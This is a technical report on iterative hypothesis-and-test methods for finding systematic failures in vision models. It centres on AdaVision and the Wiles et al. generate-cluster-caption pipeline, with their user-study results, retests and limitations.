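# Iterative hypothesis-and-test loops for finding failures in vision models

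## What a hypothesis-and-test loop is

A vision model takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the label "lemon", a box around each pedestrian, a caption, or an answer to a question. People who build or buy these models usually look for their weaknesses with a benchmark, a fixed collection of images with known right answers that produces one score. In a hypothesis-and-test loop, a person or program instead guesses, in words, at a kind of image the model gets wrong, obtains images of that kind, runs the model on them, and uses the results to make a better guess. The loop repeats until it finds a description of images on which the model often fails, or until the time or money runs out.

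In this report, the tested model is the model under examination, a failure hypothesis is a guess about how that model fails, and the prober is the person or program that makes the guess.

### How a good average hides a weak spot

In an early example from medical imaging, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The model's overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who looked through the missed cases noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Four fifths of the pneumothorax cases in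 the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients, but the model tended to miss untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

That model is old, but the problem persists. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Metadata* that hospitals often run imaging models without any record of the scanner, the image quality or the patient's demographics, so nobody can compute a separate score for the group on which a model does badly. Weaknesses in general-purpose systems can also go unmeasured. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exam for Active Observers* that scores on common image-and-text benchmarks are close to the ceiling. They then built 17 tasks that require looking back at the picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through its crossings. The best of six leading models solved 10.6% of the items, while three people averaged 96.1%. The near-perfect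 benchmark scores of the time did not reveal this weakness, though newer models have been released since the test in July 2026.

Suppose a vision model misreads 30% of pictures of lemons beside tea and 2% of all other images, and that the lemon-and-tea pictures make up 1% of all images. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.3%, so its accuracy is about 97.7%. Reducing the failure rate on the lemon-and-tea pictures to 2% would raise overall accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points.

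In a test on 1,000 random images, about ten would show lemons beside tea, and the model would get about three of them wrong. It would also make about 20 other mistakes. An engineer reading through all 23 would have to notice that three share a theme, and could dismiss so few as coincidence. A test on only 200 images would contain about two such scenes, and the model would get both right about half the time. Retrieving 50 pictures of lemons beside tea would turn up about 15 failures at once, while random sampling would need 5,000 labelled images to find as many.

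Someone must already suspect lemons and tea to think of testing the 50 pictures, and the purpose of the loop is to arrive at that suspicion. The example has a real counterpart. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier considered strong at the time often labelled lemons next to tea as "consomme", a clear soup.

### What counts as a systematic failure

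Gao and colleagues define a test as an image together with the behaviour one expects of the model on it. A group of images *t*, united by an idea a person can understand, is a systematic failure (they say "bug") when

E[test fails | image from group *t*] ≫ E[test fails | image from all images]

E is the expected value, which here means the long-run share of tests that fail. In the invented case, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is about 0.023, a ratio of 13. The sign ≫ means "far greater than" but doesn't set a threshold, so each study has to choose its own.

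The baseline is also a choice. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) compares the failure rate under a description with the rate for the same label in general. For example, lemons beside tea would be compared with all lemons rather than with all images. Suppose a model misclassified 25% of all lemon pictures and 30% of those with tea. The 30% would look very high against a low overall failure rate, but against the lemon rate it would be barely worth reporting, because the tea would have little to do with the failures.

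The definition includes a description in words so that anyone can draw fresh images that fit it and measure the failure rate again. Retesting on fresh images is also the main protection against patterns that arise by chance in a small sample. The 23 mistakes from the random test, for example, form a group with a 100% failure rate, but the group is useless because, without a description, no one can find more images that belong to it.

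A failure in this sense is a wrong answer. Some loops instead look for what Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) call attribute reliance, in which a model's score for an object depends on something other than the object. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, they found that the image half of CLIP, a model described below, recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Such reliance doesn't always cause errors. The score for "lemon" might fall from 0.95 to 0.60 whenever the cutting board disappears, but "lemon" could still be the top answer every time. A detector can also fail without attribute reliance, for example by missing a stop sign because snow covers it. The X-ray model probably both relied on the drain and missed patients who didn't have one.

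Showing that a model has failed requires knowing the right answer, but showing that it relies on an attribute requires only its scores on images with and without that attribute.

### The four steps

In the *propose* step, the prober states a failure hypothesis, such as "lemons on a table set for tea". A person can do this from experience. A language model can do it when prompted, as in Gao and colleagues' tool, which prompts one to list unusual varieties of an object or conditions that would make it hard to see. A fixed program can caption images the tested model has already got wrong and treat each caption as a hypothesis, as Wiles and colleagues do.

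Two newer kinds of prober are vision-language models (VLMs) and agents. A VLM takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can write a question about a particular picture. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to ask questions, rewarding it for each valid question that the tested model answered wrongly. An agent is a language model or VLM with a goal and a set of tools. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built an agent that writes short programs to run its own experiments on a vision model.

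*Obtain images.* The prober can retrieve existing images, generate new ones or edit one it already has. Retrieval usually relies on CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers so that an image and a fitting description have similar lists. A search for "lemon beside a cup of tea" returns the images whose lists are closest to the phrase's. Gao and colleagues used this method to search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text from the web. It works well for everyday scenes, but they expect it to do worse on satellite or biomedical images. Its results also get worse as descriptions become more complicated, especially when they specify which object does what to which.

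A text-to-image generator can make any number of pictures from a written description, including pictures of scenes that no one has photographed. No one has to label the pictures, because the prompt already names the object, such as a lemon. But the generator may draw the lemon badly, and then the tested model's apparent mistake is partly due to the bad picture. Wiles and colleagues therefore checked their findings on real photographs from Google Image Search and found similar failures.

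Editing is meant to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Photographs with and without tea also differ in lighting, crockery, angle and much else, but when an editing model removes the cup from a photograph, ideally nothing else changes. That makes editing the best of these methods for finding a cause. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, edit images by encoding them, altering the code and decoding the result. They warn, however, that encoding and decoding alone can change colours, counts or lettering, so they compare every edited image with a copy of the original that has been encoded and decoded without the edit.

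The *observe and judge* step consists of running the tested model and deciding whether its output is wrong. In the studies by Gao and colleagues, a person marks each test as passed, failed or off-topic, and a classifier's prediction passes if it names any object in the picture. If the image was generated from a prompt, a program can compare the prediction with the label in that prompt. Free-form answers are harder to judge, and many loops use a second VLM to do it.

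A changed answer at this step is not always a failure, because editing a picture or rewording a question can change the right answer. Duan and colleagues use a judge that first decides whether the original answer still holds for the altered input, without seeing the tested model's output, and then decides whether that output is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. A loop without this check would also have reported the unconfirmed 18.3%. The judge is fallible too, since human labellers agreed with between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures it confirmed.

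In the *refine* step, the prober uses the results to choose the next hypothesis. If 15 of 50 lemon pictures fail and most of the 15 show tea in a clear glass, the next hypothesis is that the model fails on lemons beside glass cups. If almost nothing fails, the prober drops the idea or tries a similar one. The choice can be made by a person, an agent reading its own log, or a formula, for example one that shifts the image search towards pictures that resemble earlier failures.

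### Closed and open loops

The last step makes the loop closed, because the tested model's responses change what the prober tests next. Without that step, the loop is open. Running a benchmark is an open loop, and so is having a language model write 10,000 questions in advance, even if the questions are clever.

Jain and colleagues use "open-loop" slightly differently, applying it to any questioner whose internal parameters stay fixed. They include earlier work that asks follow-up questions based on the tested model's first answers. Under the wider definition, such a system is a closed loop, though a very short one.

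When each round's results guide the next test, the rounds must run one after another, and a search that follows up its early finds may concentrate on one area and miss failures elsewhere. But this approach can also find more failures overall. In user studies by Gao and colleagues, people found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive tool as with a plain search over the same images.

### Where the idea came from

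The method came to vision from the testing of language models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued that a single aggregate score makes it hard to see where a model fails. They adopted behavioural testing from software engineering, which checks a program's outputs for given inputs without looking inside it. Their tool, CheckList, organises tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are kinds of test: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should leave the output alone, and changes that should push it in a known direction. Templates with slots generate hundreds of sentences to fill the cells. One commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of simple negation tests such as "I didn't love the food", and 20.8% of its predictions changed when the testers swapped place names. In a user study, practitioners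 with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. But the method still depended on a person thinking of the right cell to fill, and the grid does not change in response to the model's errors.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where people write examples meant to fool a live model, see its answer at once and try again. Other people then check that each example is fair. Across four language tasks, the share of examples confirmed as model errors ranged from 33% to 44%. These figures measure how often people trying to fool the model succeeded, not how often it fails on any describable group of inputs. The approach also costs more as models improve. The platform's creators estimate that one earlier adversarial dataset cost about a dollar per validated example, compared with 50 to 64 cents for ordinary ones. They also acknowledge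 that writers may fixate on one weakness or produce text nobody would naturally write.

AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*) joined the two ideas and automated the tedious part. A language model receives about seven existing tests on a topic and writes dozens more. The tool runs them all through the tested model and sorts them by how badly that model does. A person reviews only the top few, discards the invalid ones and files the rest under topics, and the filed tests go into the next request. The search thus moves from tests that the model passes towards tests that it fails. One user began with "This is not good", and a sentiment model gave a confidence of 0 that the remark was positive. A remark that the writer "didn't think" the pizza was any good scored 0.28. A few suggestions later, "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94.

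Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface resembling Dynabench. The tenfold gain may partly reflect practice, because these users always tried the Dynabench-like interface first, whereas the experts used their tools in random order.

A language model can write a test sentence, but in 2022 it could not produce a test image, such as a photograph of a lemon beside a cup of tea. CLIP and image generators made this step possible for images. Ribeiro and Lundberg worked with Gao and Ilharco to build AdaVision, the version of the loop for images, in which a person still directs the search.

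## AdaVision: a person steers the search

AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues released in 2022, splits the work between a person and several models. The person chooses which kinds of image to test and decides whether the tested model's answer is wrong. The other models fetch images, predict which ones the tested model will get wrong, and suggest ideas for what to test. Users work on one topic at a time, where a topic is a group of images that fit one description, such as "stop sign in snow".

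The tool has two cycles. In the test cycle, the user looks within one topic for images on which the tested model fails. In the topic cycle, the user chooses what to explore next.

### The test cycle

To test a stop sign detector, a user types "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches the LAION-5B images whose CLIP embeddings (lists of numbers that represent images or text) are nearest to the phrase's. It runs the detector on them and shows each image beside the detector's output. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. An image is off-topic if it contains no stop sign, or if the detector would never be used on such an image in practice. Users mark failures first, because the next search depends on them.

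For the second batch, AdaVision builds a new query out of the topic's text and up to three of the images the user has marked. It picks the images at random, and each image's chance of selection is proportional to

1 − y × s

Here y is 1 if the test passed and −1 if it failed, and s is the tested model's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1. A confident mistake scores close to 2 and a confident success close to 0. For example, suppose three marked images are two mistakes, made with confidence 0.9 and 0.4, and a correct answer given with confidence 0.7. Their scores are 1.9, 1.4 and 0.3, so their chances of being picked in each draw are 53%, 39% and 8%. When a model doesn't report a confidence, as with some commercial models, AdaVision sets s to 1, which gives every success a score of 0, so only failures shape the next query.

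The tool blends the embeddings of the chosen images into one, q_i, using random weights that add up to 1. It then combines q_i with the embedding of the topic's text, q_t, by spherical interpolation:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] × q_t

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is 0 the query consists only of the images, and when λ is 1 it consists only of the text. If α is 60 degrees and λ is 0.5, both weights are 0.5 / 0.866, or 0.577. If λ is 0.25, the images get a weight of 0.816 and the text 0.299, so the query stays close to the earlier failures.

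The weights in the first case add up to more than 1 because CLIP compares embeddings by their direction. Each embedding, scaled to length 1, is a point on the surface of a sphere. Spherical interpolation moves along the surface from one point to the other, so the new query also has length 1. An ordinary average of two embeddings 60 degrees apart would lie inside the sphere, with a length of 0.866.

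If the detector's first few mistakes are on pictures of signs in snow, the next query moves towards snowy signs, though the user never typed "snow". The text half of the query keeps the search from returning snowy pictures with no sign in them. Once the user notices the pattern, they can rename the topic "stop sign in snow", which moves the text half towards snowy signs too.

Two further steps save the user's time. AdaVision discards any image whose CLIP similarity to an already marked one exceeds 0.9, so the user doesn't collect near-copies of the same mistake. It also trains a small classifier on the user's marks to predict whether each new test will pass or fail, using the embeddings of the image and the tested model's answer. A second classifier predicts which images are off-topic. AdaVision then shows the failures predicted with most confidence at the top and the likely off-topic images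 at the bottom. Training takes less than a second, so the tool repeats it after every round.

Once the classifier's predictions seem good enough, users may skip the tests it predicts will pass. This saves time, but users can miss new kinds of failure. For example, a classifier trained only on failures involving snow-covered signs has no basis for flagging a sign that fails because of graffiti.

Gao and colleagues describe the test cycle as hill climbing because each round moves from the current group of images to a similar group with more failures. This kind of search can get stuck at a group that has more failures than similar groups but fewer than groups elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from a different group.

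### The topic cycle

Finding a new starting point for the search is harder than marking pictures, even for a user who is testing a single object. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, for this. AdaVision first fills in written templates with the object's name. For a stop sign, this produces prompts for unexpected places to see one, artistic representations of one, things of the same shape, and dramatic conditions in which to photograph one.

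The tool then puts GPT-3's answers into a second prompt, together with the topics the user has already explored that had high failure rates. The topics with the highest failure rates go last, because GPT-3 gave more weight to the end of a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new topics that tend to resemble the ones with high failure rates, and the user explores those that look interesting or important. Even if most suggestions are poor, they do little harm because the user can reject each one at a glance. Of the 34 people who used the suggestions in the user study, 24 said the suggestions helped.

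The templates are based on the assumption that vision models fail because of odd surroundings, unusual colours, look-alike shapes and poor visibility. The user has to suggest any other kind of weakness.

### What following earlier failures adds

Gao and colleagues tested the adaptive search on its own before giving the tool to users. They chose 12 broad topics, six for a classifier (such as "a photo of a lemon") and six for an object detector (such as "a photo of a cyclist on the road"). For each topic, they counted the failures in the first 100 images from the adaptive search and in the first 100 from a search that used only the topic's text.

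Once the adaptive search had a few failures to work from, it found more than the non-adaptive search did. The topics were too broad for the models to fail on them often, so the extra failures came from narrower groups within them.

One of the authors marked all the images, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which search had produced each one. But there is little room for bias in judging whether a classifier has named something in a photograph. A more serious limitation is that the test counts individual failures, so a search that finds 30 examples of one weakness beats a search that finds four examples each of five weaknesses.

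### The study with 40 users

In the main study, 40 people each tested a model twice, once with the full tool and once with a reduced version. Sixteen of them tested ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, on bananas and brooms. The model correctly classified about 90% of the images in each of these categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The remaining eight tested OFA-Huge, a captioning model from Alibaba that led its benchmark at the time, on scenes that a visually impaired person might meet in a kitchen or a primary school.

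The rules were lenient towards the models. The classifier failed only if it named something that was not in the picture, and the detector failed only if it missed every bicycle or stop sign present. A caption could get counts, colours, genders and ages wrong without being marked as a failure.

Each user watched a short video, practised for ten minutes on a different object and then had 15 or 20 minutes per round. They tested a different category in each round, in random order. Users were told to find as many failing topics as possible and to move on from a topic after eight failures for the detector, or ten for the other two models. A topic that reached this threshold counted as a bug.

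| Result | Full tool | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Users who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty rating (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 4.10 |

The near-doubling in individual failures had an effect size (the gain relative to how much users varied) of 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. All three gains were statistically significant, but the captioning effect, the largest, is based on only eight people.

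The study shows that the complete tool beats a plain image search that displays the model's answers, but not which part of the tool is responsible, because the reduced version lacked the adaptive search, the automatic marking and GPT-3's suggestions. The 12-topic test is some evidence that the adaptive search helps. The number of users who found several bugs rose from one to 12, but the suggestions may have contributed as much to that as the adaptive search did, since they move users on to new topics.

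The study's standard for a "bug" is looser than for a systematic failure, because users only had to collect eight or ten failures, whether from 20 images or from 200. Even so, 12 of the 40 users found no bugs in their round with the full tool.

All the participants had taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. People with this training know that a model may rely on backgrounds, and they can guess which backgrounds to try. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains in the X-ray study had a different kind of knowledge and probably would not have qualified to take part. It is unclear how well a domain expert without technical training would do with AdaVision, which matters because the tool depends on its user to recognise patterns and judge whether they are important.

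### The bugs they found

Gao and colleagues sort the discovered failures into three kinds. Some come from spurious correlations, where a model associates an object with things that often appear near it. ViT-H/14 labeled bananas on a kitchen countertop "microwave" when there was no microwave in the picture, and it labeled pictures with witch hats "cauldron". Others are hard examples, such as stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, which Google's detector missed. The third kind comes from missing knowledge of the world. OFA-Huge misidentified oven mitts and made mistakes about musical instruments that people held near their mouths.

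The snow finding would be useful as it stands to a buyer of a driving system, because it identifies a condition in which to distrust the detector. The countertop finding also suggests a cause, but the evidence for that cause is weaker because AdaVision only retrieves photographs and has no step that edits the countertop out of one.

### A retest on fresh images

The failures in a user's session don't show a topic's true failure rate, because the adaptive search retrieved many of the images based on their similarity to earlier failures. Gao and colleagues therefore retested the topics on new images. They searched LAION-5B with the topic's text alone and took the first 50 images that fit the description, leaving out any the user had already seen.

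Gao and colleagues ran the same retest on Domino, then a leading automatic method. Domino takes a labelled test set and clusters the images by their CLIP embeddings, giving extra weight to the tested model's mistakes. It then writes a caption for each cluster. They tried two ways of writing the captions: filling in templates with the language model BERT, and using the captioning model OFA. Each method supplied five descriptions for each of six objects: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. They tested ViT-H/14 and ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier.

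| Images tested | ViT-H/14 failure rate | ResNet-50 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search, such as "a photo of a lemon" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino descriptions (BERT) | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino descriptions (OFA) | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.47% | 56.93% |

ViT-H/14 failed more than three times as often on AdaVision's topics as on Domino's, and ResNet-50 failed more than twice as often. The images were new, so the high rates are not an artefact of the adaptive search.

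Gao and colleagues also say that Domino's groups are close to the baseline, but this is true only of the ImageNet row. That row uses a looser definition of failure, under which a model can be wrong for naming a real object in the picture other than the labelled one. The plain search is a fairer baseline because its images come from the same source and are judged by the same rule. ViT-H/14 failed about six times as often on Domino's descriptions as on the plain search, and 21 times as often on AdaVision's topics. For ResNet-50, the ratios were about 1.5 and 3.6. So Domino's descriptions did raise the failure rate on the stronger model, though much less than the users' topics did.

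Domino also had far fewer images to work with than AdaVision's users, who could search five billion. ImageNet's validation set holds 50 images per category, so a failure rate of 11.47% gives about six mistakes per category, which Domino had to sort into five groups. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a person's judgement from the benefit of a much larger pool of images. A program with access to the same pool might have closed part of the gap.

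The person's contribution is easier to see in the descriptions. About 62% of Domino's BERT captions and a third of its OFA captions made no sense or left out the object, so Gao and colleagues excluded them from the table. The excluded captions included "a photo of skiing at sandal" and, for lemons, "three oranges and an apple on a white background". On ViT-H/14, only 12 of the 30 BERT captions remained, and one of them, "a photo of munitions and broom", matched no image in LAION-5B.

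A caption can accurately describe images that a model got wrong but leave out what caused the mistakes. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" describes some of ViT-H/14's errors, but the model failed on only 10% of new images of that kind. An AdaVision user who tried that topic would see the model succeed on most of the images and would change the description.

Some choices in the comparison with Domino helped AdaVision. One of the authors ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, and for every object the test used the five topics in which the session had found the most failures. Gao and colleagues also helped Domino by changing one of its settings after the default produced groups containing no errors.

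ResNet-50 failed on more than half of the images in the AdaVision topics, even though users had found all of those topics by testing ViT-H/14. Topics found with one model can therefore serve as a first test of another without a new search. The result also suggests that many of these topics are difficult for classifiers in general, not just ViT-H/14.

Gao and colleagues also tested ViT-H/14 on 50 pictures per topic from Google Image Search. It failed on 23.3% of them, compared with 27.4% of a fresh set from LAION-5B, so the weaknesses were not specific to one image collection.

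The team also fine-tuned ViT-H/14, training it a little further on 600 images from the 30 topics. This raised its accuracy on new images of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2% and left its overall ImageNet accuracy at 88.4%. Fine-tuning instead on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six objects raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so about half of the gain required no knowledge of the bugs.

### What limits the method

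AdaVision uses CLIP to find images, remove near-copies and predict failures, so CLIP's weaknesses affect every stage. A user who asks for a cyclist overtaking a bus may receive buses overtaking cyclists, and has to mark each one off-topic before the search can make progress. In medicine or satellite imaging, a specialist collection could replace LAION-5B, but the search would still depend on CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP gives two kinds of scan nearly the same embedding, the search cannot move from one towards the other.

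Fixing the failures the tool finds can also take extra work. When a detector misses a bicycle, the user marks the failure but not the bicycle's location. Someone has to draw the correct boxes, or write the correct captions for a captioning model, before ordinary fine-tuning can begin.

### Whether AdaVision can still run

AdaVision's code is open, but two resources it relied on are no longer available in their original form. One is text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that suggested the topics, which OpenAI retired on January 4, 2024. This is a small obstacle, since any later language model can answer the same templates.

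The loss of LAION-5B is more awkward. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023), the non-profit that publishes it, took its datasets down on December 19. The collection had only ever contained web addresses and their accompanying text, not the pictures themselves, and LAION's filters had failed to remove these links.

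LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. Its staff compared the collection with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and links, supplied by child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any. Many of those links were probably dead already. Researchers use the remaining 5.5 billion or so pairs of links and text. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, took its images from them.

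Applicants for Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION strongly advises against using it in industry, where many people who need to test vision models work. The collection also contains nothing newer than September 2022, and pictures that have since disappeared from the web are unavailable.

AdaVision needs a search index as well as the links. *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023), a post on LAION's site, offered an index of LAION-5B for download, but LAION later withdrew the dataset and urged everyone to delete or clean the old data. A new user therefore needs an index of Re-LAION-5B or a different source of pictures. Gao and colleagues designed the tool to work with any large unlabelled collection, or with an image generator, in place of LAION-5B. A generator suits this loop better than it suits most others, because the user already looks at the pictures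 and can mark badly drawn ones off-topic.

So the method is usable, but nobody can rerun the 2022 experiments exactly. Their failure rates are for models that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Human-guided tools since 2025

Later tools keep a person in charge but rely more on supporting models. *VibE* (2025) is a visual workflow in which developers form hypotheses about groups of related images and check them against the tested model's performance. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models and VLMs to help a person validate a vision model.

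*GH-ESD* (2025) runs its method as an automatic pipeline in the published experiments, but the version its developers built for practical use lets a person intervene at every stage. The user discusses possible failures in a chat window beside a gallery of the data, reviews the hypotheses the system has written and submits the most promising. The program then finds matching examples and tests statistically whether the model does worse on them. Users of this tool mainly select hypotheses, whereas AdaVision's users spent most of their time marking pictures.

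*IKIWISI* (2025) is meant to let lay people as well as engineers test a VLM, including those who want to know whether a model works for their own needs. It turns the model's answers into visual patterns, from which people can judge the model's reliability without a set of right answers.

*Vipera* (2025) tests image generators, which fall outside this report's definition of a vision model, but its user study can separate the effect of the AI's suggestions from that of a better display, which AdaVision's study could not. In the *Vipera* study, 24 people, four of them expert auditors, examined the generator Stable Diffusion XL with different versions of the tool. One version lacked the AI's support for the audit, and another lacked both that support and the scene graph, a diagram of what the pictures contain. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) also examines how people and AI divide the work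 of auditing, again for generative systems.

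## Generate, cluster, caption and retest

In 2022, Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind automated almost the whole search for failures. Their pipeline makes test images with a text-to-image generator and groups the ones the tested model gets wrong. A captioning model describes each group, and the generator makes new images from the description to test whether the failure rate goes up.

### How the pipeline works

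The search starts from a label, such as "fly". Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator, produces images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the tested model classifies them. The share it misclassifies is the baseline error rate. A mistake counts only if the model's top three predictions include neither the right label nor a closely related one.

The program groups the mistakes by wrong answer, so all the flies labelled "bee" go together. Within each group, a separate vision model measures how similar the pictures are. The program links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster.

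Flamingo, a captioning model, then describes the cluster in short sentences, following three examples the researchers wrote by hand. One cluster's caption described a sharply focused fly on a yellow flower with a blurred green background. This caption is the failure hypothesis. Imagen generates a new batch of images from it, and the program compares the failure rate on that batch with the baseline. The program can also compare the rates of one specific mistake, such as answering "bee". Both comparisons use images generated by Imagen, so the rates may differ from those for photographs.

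The last step shortens the caption. The program tests each of its sentences separately with the plain prompt, keeps the most promising one and tries dropping its adjectives, which in one case changed "It is on a yellow flower" to "it is on a flower".

### Three failures in ResNet-50

Wiles and colleagues first tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They drew three labels at random but chose by hand which wrong answer to look for with each.

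| Label and added description | Any counted mistake | One specific mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The flower made the bee mistake about 500 times as likely, and the net made the fence mistake about 3,700 times as likely.

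Measuring such small rates takes many images. For each rate, the team generated images with Imagen until ResNet-50 had made the specific mistake 20 times. At the rates in the table, that takes about 1.4 million images of plain flies, about 2,800 of flies on flowers, and about nine million of plain Persian cats. For each hypothesis, the team used 20 machines, each with eight of Google's TPU v4 chips.

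The team repeated the fly and crayfish tests ten times with smaller samples. The plain prompts produced no bee or fence mistakes, while the descriptions produced them at average rates of 0.58% and 2.09%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Two stronger classifiers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/8, had a milder form of the same weakness. The flower made them 114 and 13.5 times as likely, respectively, to call a fly a bee.

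### Checks on other generators and real photographs

A high failure rate on Imagen's pictures could come from errors in the pictures rather than in the vision model being tested. Bees and flowers often appear together in photographs, so a generator trained on such photographs might draw something bee-like when the prompt mentions a flower. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures and found that 3.95% did not show the right object, and 1.45% showed something from a different family. Errors on that scale matter when the failure rates are below 1%. The check also used plain prompts, so it can't show whether adding a flower to the prompt makes these errors more common.

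Better evidence comes from other image sources. In images from OpenAI's generator DALL·E 2, ResNet-50 classified none of 30 plain flies as bees, but nine of 30 flies on flowers. It classified none of 30 plain crayfish as chainlink fences, but four of 30 crayfish in a net. In photographs from Google Image Search, again 30 per query, the bee mistakes rose from zero to two with flowers, and the fence mistakes rose from zero to four with a net. The two bee mistakes are weak evidence, since both would fall among the flower pictures about a quarter of the time even if flowers made no difference.

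The team later ran the pipeline on 36 more pairs of right and wrong labels, then checked the resulting descriptions by testing five ResNet-50s on the first 100 search results for each prompt. In six cases the description raised the failure rate on real photographs too. For example, the models labeled flying robins "hummingbird" 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. The rate on Imagen's flying robins was similar, at 7.35%.

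In the other 30 cases, the classifiers never made the predicted mistake on the real photographs, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. That is plausible for a failure rate of 0.1%, but some of the 30 failures had much higher rates on generated images. ResNet-50 labelled 75% of Imagen's white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball", and 41.67% of its white, fluffy feather boas "maltese dog". If those rates held for photographs, ResNet-50 would make dozens of mistakes on 100 of them. Either the search returned pictures that didn't fit the description, or the failures depended on how Imagen renders envelopes and feather boas.

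The highest rates also seem to come from very few pictures. For instance, five mistakes in 12 pictures would give 41.67%, and five in 28 would give 17.86%, which appears several times in the results.

### Adversarial datasets

Wiles and colleagues also used the pipeline to produce failures in bulk. They had Flamingo caption the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a dataset that is hard for classifiers. Imagen generated up to 1,000 images from each caption, and the program kept up to ten that the tested model misclassified. This produced 28,180 failures for a ResNet-50 and 11,397 for a ViT-B/16, a stronger classifier with a different architecture.

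The team trained four more copies of each classifier from different random starting points to test whether these pictures fool only the model that selected them. The new ResNet-50s failed on 62% to 68% of the pictures that had fooled the original ResNet-50, but the ViTs failed on only about 19%. The pictures that had fooled the original ViT were harder for both kinds of model, with the new ViTs failing on about 75% of them and the ResNets on 81%. A buyer who wants one test set for several models would therefore do better to build it against the strongest model available.

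These datasets don't establish systematic failures, though, because the program never compared a caption's failure rate with a baseline. A caption could contribute ten pictures even if the vision model failed on only 1% of 1,000 pictures for that caption.

Adding 80% of the ViT pictures to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining 20% from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by about half a percentage point. Up to ten pictures could come from the same caption, so many of the held-out pictures may have shared a caption with training pictures, which would make this test easier.

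### Where the loop is shallow

The pipeline is a closed loop because the tested model's mistakes determine the captions, and the captions determine the next pictures. After that, the only refinement is to shorten the caption. This narrows down which words matter by showing that the flower raises the failure rate with or without "yellow". But no step changes the scene to find out why the flower has this effect. ResNet-50 might misclassify a fly as a bee because of the petals, because flies on flowers tend to face a certain way, or because Imagen draws them with more fur.

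The Persian cat example shows what the program misses as a result. The program found that a green background makes ResNet-50 more likely to answer "snow leopard". The researchers noticed that mistakes involving wild animals were more common when the cat was outdoors, so they tried a cat walking in the snow. The snow leopard rate rose to 0.016%, five times the rate for the green background, and the overall failure rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. The program was unlikely to find this because Imagen rarely generates a Persian cat in the snow unless prompted to. A prober that followed up the green background with other outdoor scenes might have found it.

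Imagen also distorts the search by generating some rare cases too often. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with roughly one in 10,000 real crayfish, so the pipeline could easily report a failure on blue crayfish that almost nobody will encounter.

Captions can also omit the detail that matters. One crayfish had a pattern that obviously resembled a chainlink fence, but Flamingo described it as orange, very detailed and facing the camera, with two antennae. Images generated from that caption wouldn't reproduce the mistake, so the program would discard the hypothesis.

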